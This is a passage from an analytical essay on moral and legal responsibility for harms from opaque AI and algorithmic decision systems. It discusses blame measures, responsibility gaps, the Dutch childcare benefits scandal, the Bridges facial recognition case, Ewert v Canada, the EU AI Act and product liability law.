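| **Developer** | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Purchasing manager** | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| **Each panel member** | 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If the manager had kept the report to himself, and the members had no reason to ask for one, the last figure for each member would fall to 0.01, while his would stay at 0.20. An organisation that withholds what it has learned about a system therefore reduces its staff's blame but not its own.

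### When everyone expects the others to go ahead

Each panel member may be certain that the other two will refuse the cleaner however she herself votes. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers gives a definition, based on work by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, under which a person is responsible for an outcome only if they believed they could have made it less likely. In that case no member believes this, so none of them is responsible for the refusal, even though all three voted for it. Beckers finds this kind of result unacceptable.

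He proposes instead that a person is responsible for an outcome if they had control over their act, the act caused the outcome, and they believed that some other act would have done one of two things:

- made the outcome less likely, or
- left it just as likely, but made it less likely that they would be a cause of it.

Each member is responsible, because a member who voted for the cleaner would not have been one of the people who took away her grant, even though that one vote would not have saved it.

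The first condition takes priority because of cases like this one. A man believes there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody else will set off a bomb. He turns on a switch that makes the explosion certain but, because of the way the switches interact, reduces the chance that he will be a cause of it from 60 to 40 per cent. He can hardly defend himself by pointing to the lower chance.

Beckers also defines a person's degree of responsibility as the amount by which they could have lowered the probability of the outcome, plus a weight times the amount by which they could have lowered the probability of causing it. He leaves the weight open. For a member who expects a 3–0 vote and a 2 per cent error rate, the first amount is 0 and the second is 0.02. With a weight of 1/2, her degree of responsibility is 0.01, the same as her degree of blame on Chockler and Halpern's measure. If she expects a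 2–1 vote with herself in the majority, Beckers's formula gives 0.03 and Chockler and Halpern's measure gives 0.02.

As Beckers formulates it, the definition uses the person's own probabilities, so a member who is completely certain that the score is right bears no responsibility, however bad her reasons are. To avoid rewarding overconfidence, a judge would have to substitute the probabilities she ought to have had, as in the drug case. A member who has studied the report and correctly puts the chance of error at 1 in 1,000 still counts as responsible if the score is wrong. She may not be to blame, however, because Beckers treats responsibility as necessary for blame but not sufficient.

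### What the numbers leave out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and the alternatives open to them out of their measure of blame. Suppose the panel refuses 100 applicants with cash wages and "high risk" scores, about 20 of whom are honest. Refusing them all might be defensible if the only alternative was to pay all 100, but it would be inexcusable if the panel could have told the two groups apart by asking for employers' letters. Each member's degree of blame is 0.10 per applicant in both cases.

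The basic measure also ignores the size of a person's contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can hold 999, and another dumps 100, the porch collapses and both have the same degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights. But it is hard to know what the weights should measure in the cleaner's case, where one party built a faulty program and others didn't read about the fault.

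A person can be responsible for something they didn't cause. Beckers gives the example of a ship's captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on board. The head of the council may be responsible for the panel in this sense without having heard of the classifier.

Finally, the results depend on how the judge describes the situation. The table gives the purchasing manager a degree of 1 on the assumption that, without the classifier, the panel would have treated the cleaner fairly. If the members distrusted anyone with cash wages and would have refused her anyway, buying the classifier made no difference and his degree may be 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) regards this as an advantage, because it makes people argue about which description of the events is better, as lawyers already do. This is reasonable, but it means the formula can't resolve a dispute between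 a developer and a council about what the panel would have done.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

The cleaner's case is fairly easy because a report existed and nobody read it. Some philosophers think that opaque systems can cause harm for which nobody at all is responsible. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reduce his argument to three steps:

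1. When an AI system can learn and adjust itself as it works, people find it very hard, and sometimes impossible, to control or predict what it does.
2. A person can be morally responsible for what a system does only if people can control and predict it well enough.
3. So when they can't, no human being is responsible for what the system does.

Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a radiologist who thinks that a patient's tumour may be malignant. A diagnostic system, which has a better record than he does, classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the system, the radiologist would have kept to his first opinion.

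The second step of the argument is too strong if it means that people must be able to predict each error. The radiologist, like the nurse who had a classifier's track record, could know roughly how often the system was wrong, and he chose to take that risk. The council could have used the validation report to learn the same about its own classifier, so both the radiologist and the council made decisions that can be judged.

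We may still conclude that nobody did anything wrong. If the hospital tested the system well and deferring to it was the best option, the death was bad luck, like a death from a known but rare complication of surgery. Lang and colleagues object that this assumes, without argument, that a doctor who meets the accepted standard of care has done all that morality requires. They have a point about explanations, because a surgeon can usually tell the family what went wrong in a failed operation, while the radiologist can tell them only that the system is usually right.

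### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the trouble with AI is an abundance of responsible people. By responsible he means answerable, which people are for something if others can reasonably ask them to explain and justify their part in it. In his view, someone is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

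Kiener supports this with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to tell the parents that it was just bad luck and nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if all he can say is that he did his best and couldn't stop. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason we fail to act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver was obliged to guard against hitting anyone, and part of the next best thing is to answer to the family.

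If a driverless lorry hits the child, many more people are in the driver's position. Engineers wrote the software, testers checked it, regulators set the standards, designers decided when it should alert its user, and the user relied on it. They all contributed to the accident and had some obligation to guard against it. In the cleaner's case, the developer, the manager and the panel all owe her an answer.

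Kiener follows Zimmerman in holding that a person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people become involved. Someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, because the presence of other wrongdoers is no excuse. This conflicts with Chockler and Halpern's measure, which gives each member of a unanimous panel of three half the responsibility of a member who casts a deciding vote, and each member of a unanimous panel of eleven a sixth. Kiener is more convincing here, since a council shouldn't be able to make its officials less responsible by appointing eight more who will vote the same way. Chockler and Halpern themselves suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

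Abundance creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. But Kiener also says that people with a higher degree of responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. This makes the dilemma less serious than he suggests. It isn't arbitrary for the cleaner to start with the developer and the manager, because their acts made the difference however the panel voted, and they had the report before the panel did.

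One objection is that gaps in blame remain even if everybody is answerable. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harm, it is unclear why we would also need someone to blame, unless their answers reveal a fault. When the panel members answer, they have to admit that they didn't read the report, and the cleaner can blame them for that. The radiologist's answer reveals no fault, so blaming him would be unfair. But the dead patient's family may still feel that something is missing if forty people each explain that they did nothing wrong.

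### Sharing out the tasks

Lang and colleagues accept that responsibility gaps exist and want people to fill them voluntarily. They distinguish four gaps, each involving a task that a doctor could normally perform but that an opaque system makes difficult or impossible.

| Gap | The task | Who should take it on, according to Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipatory** | Foreseeing where the system's errors will fall and preventing harm from them | The developer |
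| **Explanatory** | Telling patients how the system arrived at its output | The hospital and its staff |
| **Retrospective accountability** | Answering for harm that has already happened, for example by paying compensation | The hospital and its staff |
| **Corrective** | Making sure that the same error doesn't happen again | The developer |

They don't think that these people are to blame for the errors. They argue that everyone involved chose to accept a system that nobody can fully understand, knowing that it would sometimes be wrong, and so they should share the consequences rather than leave them all to a single doctor. They consider it praiseworthy to take on a responsibility gap, and wrong but not blameworthy to refuse. This idea comes from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who thinks that people sometimes have to choose between doing more than duty requires and doing something wrong.

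Sharing the tasks is sensible, but this division gives the developer too much of the work of anticipating errors. The developer knows how it trained the system, but only the hospital knows which patients it sees, what its X-rays look like and which diagnoses later proved wrong. Epic's sepsis model, for example, did well at some hospitals and badly at others. It would be better to require the developer to disclose the system's known weaknesses and the hospital to look for new ones and report them to the developer.

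Lang and colleagues are also too pessimistic about correcting errors. They say that if a system is opaque, nobody can determine why it misdiagnosed a particular mammogram or tell it how to avoid similar mistakes. Yet the husky-and-wolf researchers could show people that their classifier relied on snow without explaining its calculations. A developer that uses opacity as a defence should first have to show that it has looked for faults of this kind.

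The scheme also depends on people volunteering to take responsibility. A hospital might worry that a doctor who says "this was our responsibility" is inviting a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues reply that if the system reduces errors overall, the hospital should also face fewer claims overall. That doesn't help the hospital much with a claim it already faces, and companies that keep their accuracy figures confidential seem unlikely to volunteer.

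### How limited choices affect people's sense of responsibility

Organisations often put a person in charge of an AI system partly so that somebody will be responsible if it goes wrong. But software can limit what that person may do. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how such limits affect people's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out any others.

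A correct action was available in each of the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced one. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six options, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The one-option group also made better decisions in the first nine situations, because the software had in effect made the decisions for them. The groups with two or four options did no better than the group with six. In this experiment, the support improved safety only when it left people with no real choice. The one-option group could still reject the single action, but across all groups participants rejected every option in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

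No participant could have prevented the last crash, whether they had one option or six, and on the simplest description of the situation everyone's degree of responsibility for it was 0. But participants with several options had reason to think that another choice might have saved the drone. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on the choice they thought they had, which is closer to Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame. A company could exploit this by giving its staff several options that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

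The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. The participants were probably not experienced drone pilots, and no real drone was at risk. The findings about other parties are less clear. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between groups. Faas and colleagues say in their summary that judgments about the AI system didn't change either, but their results include a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

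### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay large sums. About 583,000 households receive this benefit, according to the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The benefits office, Toeslagen, which was then part of the tax administration, used a risk classification model to select applications for officials to check by hand.

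Until July 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. In July 2020, the regulator concluded that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the office hadn't needed to use nationality, because less intrusive methods were available. What each party knew or could have found out is a separate question.

The officials who checked the selected files had the least information about the model. However, an official who was not told why the model had selected a file could still have judged the parents' documents, and the selection itself was not proof of fraud. An official who stopped payments to a family whose papers were in order therefore could not blame the model's opacity for that decision.

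The official would have found it harder to discover that the selection itself was unfair. Suppose one applicant in five wasn't Dutch, but half of the selected files came from non-Dutch applicants. An official with ten files would typically have seen about five from non-Dutch applicants. Even with a fair selection, about one official in thirty would get five or more, so a stack like this might have made the official suspicious but wouldn't have proved that the selection was unfair. The office had thousands of files and could have found out by counting.

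The office could have learned about the nationality indicator without counting. A model's list of inputs can be known even if the way it combines them is opaque, and whoever decided to include nationality knew it was there. For parents, this was shallow opacity in Müller's sense, because the office could have told them. Matthias's argument doesn't apply to this fault, because people had full control over whether to use the indicator.

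People outside the office had also complained. The trade publication Nextens reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax administration was recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents lost their childcare benefit, nearly all of them of foreign origin. The risk model was separate from the spreadsheet and used a different piece of information, so these complaints didn't reveal the model's indicator. But they gave the office good reason to ask where else it was using nationality.

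It is less clear what the finance ministry knew before 2019. On 8 July that year, the regulator asked how the office used people's first nationality, according to an internal finance ministry note, *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. The reply was late, and the regulator demanded one by 20 September. In the note, the head of the tax administration was asked to approve the answer. By then, neither he nor the ministry could plausibly say that the issue had never occurred to them.

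After the regulator's report, it was even harder to claim ignorance. In written questions to the government, members of the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, expressed shock that the benefits office had broken data protection law in three instances. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) confirms that the responsible minister, a state secretary, had already accepted the regulator's conclusions. Yet the office's managers didn't adopt an assessment of the model's privacy risks until March 2021, eight months after the report. Such an assessment is most useful before an organisation starts using a system, when it can still prevent harm.

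A later letter to parliament mentioned another indicator that earlier letters hadn't explicitly discussed, which was how long the applicant had held a Dutch citizen service number. Babies born in the Netherlands get one soon after birth, so an adult with a recent number has probably moved there from abroad. Removing the question about Dutch nationality would therefore not have been enough to stop the model from treating immigrants differently. Parliament could have learned this from a full list of the inputs, with an explanation of what each one revealed about people.

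Many people therefore owe the parents an answer, as Kiener would expect, but there is a reason to start with those who chose the indicators and those who managed the office. They could have found the fault with the least effort, while an official with a stack of files could not have removed it. Answering for the model is also different from compensating people for its effects. The government has since commissioned research to help it decide whether to offer compensation for the use of the model, and in what form.

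## Applying the law: duties to know, duties to find out and liability without fault

People harmed by a decision that rested on an opaque system may want compensation or a ruling that somebody broke the law. Whether they succeed depends on what they have to prove, and especially on whether they must prove what somebody knew. The table lists the main legal standards, from most to least dependent on knowledge, and shows how each applies to the death of Ruth's patient, whose pneumonia the classifier missed on a bedside X-ray.

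| Standard | What must be proved | In the pneumonia case |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual knowledge or recklessness** | The person knew the relevant fact, or knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Ruth read the warning about bedside X-rays and ignored it |
| **What a reasonable person would have known** | A reasonable person in the same position would have known of the risk and prevented the harm | A careful doctor would have read the guide and kept the patient on antibiotics |
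| **Duty to investigate** | Someone with a duty to find out did not take reasonable steps to do so | The hospital never checked how well the classifier works on bedside X-rays |
| **Liability without fault** | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The classifier was defective, and the patient died because of it |

Liability for serious crimes and fraud usually requires actual knowledge or recklessness. Courts often treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, as the judge did with one of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. In the United States, people who claim that the police misled a judge to get an arrest warrant, as Robert Dillon does, generally have to prove that an officer lied or was reckless about the truth.

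Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have known. Ruth's ignorance wouldn't protect her if a careful doctor would have known what she didn't, but the family would still have to prove that her carelessness caused the death.

A claimant who relies on a duty to investigate may not need to prove any harm. The complaint is that an organisation failed to investigate, and it can succeed even if there was nothing to find. Courts in Britain and Canada have each decided such a case.

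### Facial recognition in South Wales

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events. Cameras filmed the crowd, and software compared each face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) estimates that the system may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near the cameras twice. He wasn't on a watchlist, but he took the police to court.

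One of Bridges's arguments concerned the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. He claimed that the police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased against women or ethnic minorities, though he didn't claim that it was.

The lower court rejected this because it saw no suggestion that, when the police began using the software in April 2017, they had recognised or ought to have recognised that it might discriminate.

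In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), three Court of Appeal judges unanimously disagreed. They accepted that there was no evidence of bias in this software, but thought that the lower court had "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists to stop an authority from accidentally overlooking important information, so an authority that lacks the information must try to get it. The judges added that the law requires only reasonable steps.

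The police argued that human review was a safeguard, since officers acted on a match only after two people, at least one of them a police officer, had decided to. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that checking each match did not show the police whether the software was biased.

The police also relied on figures from one of their own officers, who had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. Of these, 208 were false, and 98.5 per cent of the false alerts concerned people he classed as white north European. But he didn't know who had walked past the cameras without setting off an alert, because the system deleted their images almost immediately.

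Without that information, his figures could mean almost anything. About 205 of the false alerts concerned white people, and three concerned everyone else. If one passer-by in ten was not white, false alerts were about eight times as common among white people. If only one in 200 was not white, they were nearly three times as common among everyone else. (With only three alerts in one group, either result could also owe a lot to chance.)

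The police also could not find out what they needed to know from the manufacturer. One of its employees told the court that the training images contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but said the details were commercially sensitive. An expert witness for Bridges replied that, without those details, neither he nor the police could tell whether the software was biased. The judges thought the company's secrecy might be understandable but did not release the police from their own duty.

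This matters for anyone relying on opacity as a defence. The police couldn't inspect the training images, but they could have paid volunteers of different backgrounds to walk past the cameras, or asked an independent laboratory to test the software. An authority that can't arrange either test can decline to use the system.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the dilemma as how to divide the burden of testing for discrimination between the government and the person affected. The ruling places that burden on the government, which is able to do the testing. Bridges had no access to the software, and a claimant who had to prove bias before anybody tested for it would almost always lose.

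The court declared that the police had not complied with the equality duty. It also declared that their use of the technology had breached Bridges's right to privacy, because no clear rules limited where they could use it or whom they could put on a watchlist, and that their data protection assessment was inadequate. It awarded no damages and did not order the police to test the software. The Court of Appeal's *Order* (2020) records that each side agreed to pay its own costs.

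### What later tests found

The judges hoped that every police force planning to use facial recognition would do everything reasonable to make sure its software wasn't biased. A year later, London's Metropolitan Police received government funding for tests, and the National Physical Laboratory (2023), the UK's measurement institute, examined software from the manufacturer in Bridges's case.

The police also use facial recognition after a crime, to search about 19 million photographs in the Police National Database. The software comes from another company, Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police forces and other agencies make about 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office commissioned an independent test in winter 2023, ten years after the police got this search tool.

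The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reused photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets from the Metropolitan Police's earlier test and searched for these people among about 180,000 police photographs. The results depended heavily on the threshold, the similarity score needed for a match.

| Person in the picture | Searches with a false match at a threshold of 0.8, when the person was not in the database | Searches that found the right person at a threshold of 0.9 |
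|---|---|---|
| **White** | 0.04% | 91% |
| **Asian** | 4.0% | 98% |
| **Black** | 5.5% | 87% |

Averages for each ethnic group do not show differences between men and women. At 0.8, the false match rate was 0.4 per cent for Black men and 9.9 per cent for Black women. At 0.9, there were no false matches, but the software missed about 8 per cent of the people it should have found.

These rates may not hold in real investigations. The test photographs were mostly clear, whereas police often search with images from security cameras. The real database also holds about a hundred times as many photographs, which gives each search more chances to find a lookalike. The person at risk from a false match is the lookalike in the database, who may have had nothing to do with the crime. As the researchers point out, a false match doesn't directly affect the unknown person in the search image.

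Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, long before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. The council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

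At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. A possible match is useful only if it is correct, and we can't tell from these figures how many of the lost ones were. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 removed all the false matches and only about one correct match in twelve. Real searches use worse pictures, so the police probably lost a larger share of the correct matches. To decide whether to keep the higher threshold, they needed to count correct and false matches separately.

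The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. However, according to the Home Office's summary, the software at the police's setting found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person was in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, it did so in fewer than 92 per cent, so the police's setting was presumably lower.

The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about the bias only the week before, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm, which had settings with no significant difference between groups, and that the police had reissued their training on checking matches by eye. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate.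 Upgrading the existing software may also have been a quicker remedy. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the database was running version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available, and that Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias.

As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests caused by these searches. (The Southampton arrest that Eastern Eye described became public later.) The elected commissioners who oversee the police said they knew of no case in which the bias had harmed anyone, but that this was "more by luck than design", as Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

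Once the police chiefs had the results, they could no longer break the equality duty by failing to find out, but they still had to take the results seriously when choosing a threshold. The Court of Appeal had said in Bridges's case that an authority which rigorously considers the effect on equality may decide how much weight to give it. Going back to the lower threshold could therefore have been lawful under this duty if the chiefs had weighed the bias properly. A separate part of the Equality Act prohibits discrimination itself, but a claimant who relied on that part would have to prove that discrimination had occurred.

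### Risk scores in Canadian prisons

The second case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), concerned five psychological and actuarial tools, which assess prisoners for psychopathy or estimate how likely they are to reoffend. The legal question was whether anyone had checked that the results were accurate for a particular group. The case did not involve AI, but the question would have been the same for an opaque classifier.

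Jeffrey Ewert, who belongs to the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The prison service had considered scores from some of these tools when deciding his security level, his requests for escorted leave and whether to recommend parole. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people.

Section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The service argued that this only required it to keep accurate records. Two of the nine judges agreed, but the majority held that a risk score is information about an offender, so the service also had to take reasonable steps to find out whether its scores were accurate.

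The service had not checked whether these tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, although it had known of concerns since 2000. Ewert began filing complaints in April of that year. The service said it would get an independent opinion but never did. In 2005, it closed his complaint because it was reviewing its tools, but ten years later there was no evidence that it had finished the relevant research. It had done such research on some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, so it could hardly say that the research was impossible.

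Ewert could not prove that the scores were wrong. His expert witness thought that cultural differences probably affected the tools to some degree, but couldn't say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate. The Federal Court of Appeal therefore ruled against him, holding that he had to show that the tools gave false results or were likely to. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the question was whether the service had taken reasonable steps to avoid using inaccurate information, not whether it had used any. A claimant may still need to show some reason for doubt, and the service's own long-standing concerns provided one.

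The same evidence was not enough for Ewert's constitutional claims. To show that using the tools was arbitrary, he had to prove that their use had no rational connection to the aim of predicting risk. To show discrimination, he would have needed evidence that the tools did overestimate the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. Nobody had done the research, so he lost both claims. An authority's failure to investigate can therefore breach one duty and also protect the authority from claims that depend on the missing facts.

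Eighteen years after Ewert first complained, the court declared that the prison service had breached section 24(1). To keep using the tools, the service would at least have to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. But the declaration didn't overturn any decision about Ewert, and he would have to bring a separate case to challenge one.

Researchers later tested revised versions of two such tools. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a study of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men with convictions for sexual crimes. For Static-99R, an updated version of a tool that Ewert had challenged, the predicted reoffending rates for Indigenous men matched the actual rates, and the researchers found no evidence of cultural bias. Its scores were somewhat less accurate at separating men who reoffended from those who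 did not among Indigenous men than among white men, with areas under the curve of 0.66 and 0.72 respectively. The other tool, Static-2002R, overestimated how often Indigenous men would reoffend, though that analysis included only 101 of them.

The prison service may have been right that one of its tools could be trusted, but it still breached its duty because it had no good reason to believe this at the time. Clifford similarly held that his shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

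Duties of this kind remove much of the advantage of staying ignorant. If a hospital has a duty to test its classifiers, a lack of test results is evidence of a breach. Their weakness is the remedy, since Bridges and Ewert both won declarations but no damages, and a declaration may not worry an authority that expects testing to be expensive or embarrassing.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of deployers

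The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets out in advance what organisations must do when they use "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that the police use to recognise faces or that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits, as well as many medical devices. Under Article 26, a deployer must:

- use the system according to the developer's instructions;
- put trained, competent people with enough authority in charge of overseeing it;
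- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose;
- monitor how the system works, and if there is reason to think that it endangers health, safety or people's rights, stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic records for at least six months, where it controls them.

In many cases, deployers must also tell people that they are using such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

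Other articles determine what the deployer can know. The developer's instructions must state how accurate the system is and describe known circumstances that could make it dangerous. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it works for particular groups of people. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations and stay alert to automation bias.

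If these rules had applied to Ruth's hospital, it would have had to put someone in charge who understood the classifier's limits, including the problem with bedside X-rays. It could not have left each doctor to decide whether to open the guide.

But Article 26 doesn't impose a general duty to test a system before using it. If the developer had never discovered the problem with bedside X-rays, the hospital could have followed the instructions and still missed it until patients were harmed. Article 27 goes further for public bodies and some private companies, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Before first using certain high-risk systems, they must assess which groups the system could harm and how. That is closer to what the judges expected of South Wales Police, although organisations can do this assessment without testing the system.

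None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as policing and benefits, and in August 2027 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Systems on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must eventually comply. Deployers who break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

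### The American rule on health tools

A US federal rule gives hospitals and other health organisations that receive federal money a narrower duty to investigate. The duty covers "patient care decision support tools", which need not involve AI. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, these include tools for assessing patients' health, recommending treatment or deciding who is eligible for it, but not tools for scheduling or staffing.

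Under 45 CFR 92.210 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), organisations must make "reasonable efforts" to identify any tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool they find, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using it will lead to discrimination. These duties have applied since May 2025, and the rule was still in the Code on 8 February 2026.

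What counts as reasonable depends partly on whether the organisation has a process for evaluating its tools. According to National Law Review, such a process may include asking the developer for information, reading medical journals and looking at complaints. The health department did not prescribe particular ways of reducing the risk. A hospital can therefore comply without knowing how a tool combines its inputs, as long as it can find out what those inputs are.

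But a list of inputs won't reveal every problem. The emergency department's classifier that marked a man "can wait" because of his address might have no input for race or national origin. The duty to look for risky tools would then probably not cover it, even if it treated some ethnic groups much worse than others. In the Dutch benefits model, the length of time someone had held a citizen service number played a role similar to that of the address. Another part of the American rule prohibits discrimination through any such tool, whatever its inputs, but somebody would first have to notice the discrimination, which would require the hospital to compare the tool's results for different groups of patients.

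### Liability for a defective product

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under a directive from 1985.

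A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. A court has to consider the product's instructions, how people can be expected to use it and the effects of any learning it does after its sale. The developer of Ruth's classifier might argue that the guide had warned doctors about bedside X-rays. The court would consider that warning, but under the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

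The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination on its own, so the family of Ruth's patient could make a claim under it, but the cleaner who lost her housing grant could not. The directive applies to manufacturers, importers and others who supply a product or substantially modify it, so claims against Ruth or the hospital for using the classifier carelessly would still fall under ordinary national law.

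The family would have to prove that the classifier was defective, that they had suffered damage covered by the directive and that the defect had caused it. Proving the defect and the cause could be very hard with an opaque system, so the directive helps claimants. If they make a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

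A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. If the claimant does so, the court must presume that the defect or link exists, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it.

Suppose tests show that the defective classifier misses 40 per cent of pneumonia cases on bedside X-rays, while a sound version would miss 10 per cent. Out of 100 bedside patients with pneumonia, it would miss 40, about 30 of them because of the defect. The chance that the defect caused any particular miss is therefore 75 per cent, and the family can show this without knowing anything about the classifier's calculations. If the defective version missed only 15 per cent, the chance would be one in three, and the family would probably need other evidence. In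 either case, they would also have to show that the missed diagnosis caused the death, since the patient might have died even with treatment.

### The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect

The rules described so far do not depend on what anyone knew, but the directive also provides a defence that does. A manufacturer is not liable if it can prove that, when the product went on the market or while it was still under the manufacturer's control, the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

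According to the directive's preamble, this defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the manufacturer knew or even what a reasonable manufacturer would have known. If a university had published a paper showing that classifiers trained on standing patients fail on bedside X-rays, a developer would still be liable even if neither it nor any of its competitors had read the paper.

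The knowledge does have to be accessible. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 1997, in a case about the same defence in the older directive. The court's adviser gave the example of a discovery published only in Chinese, in a local journal that never circulated outside Manchuria. He thought a European manufacturer couldn't be expected to know of it.

A developer cannot rely on the defence merely because its classifier is opaque, since the defence requires that nobody could have discovered the defect. If an ordinary test would have revealed the defect, the defence fails even if nobody can follow the classifier's calculations. The developers of the dog-or-wolf program could have found its fault in their own test results, and the developer of the pneumonia classifier could have compared its results on standing and bedside X-rays. The defence is more plausible for a fault that appears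 only in a rare combination of circumstances that no known method would have led anyone to test.

A manufacturer can also keep control of software for years by supplying updates. A developer that sells a classifier in 2027 and is still updating it in 2030 can't rely only on what people could have discovered in 2027. If researchers in 2029 published a way to find the fault, the defence would probably fail against a claim over a patient's death in 2030.

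EU countries can exclude this defence by keeping existing rules that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, or by introducing such rules for particular kinds of product if they can justify them. In a country with such a rule for medical software, the family would not have to argue about anyone's knowledge of the defect.

They would still have to watch their own. Claimants have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible for it. A family may not realise for years that a classifier contributed to a death. If nobody has started proceedings within ten years of the product going on the market, the right to compensation generally ends, however good the family's reasons for not knowing. (The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.)
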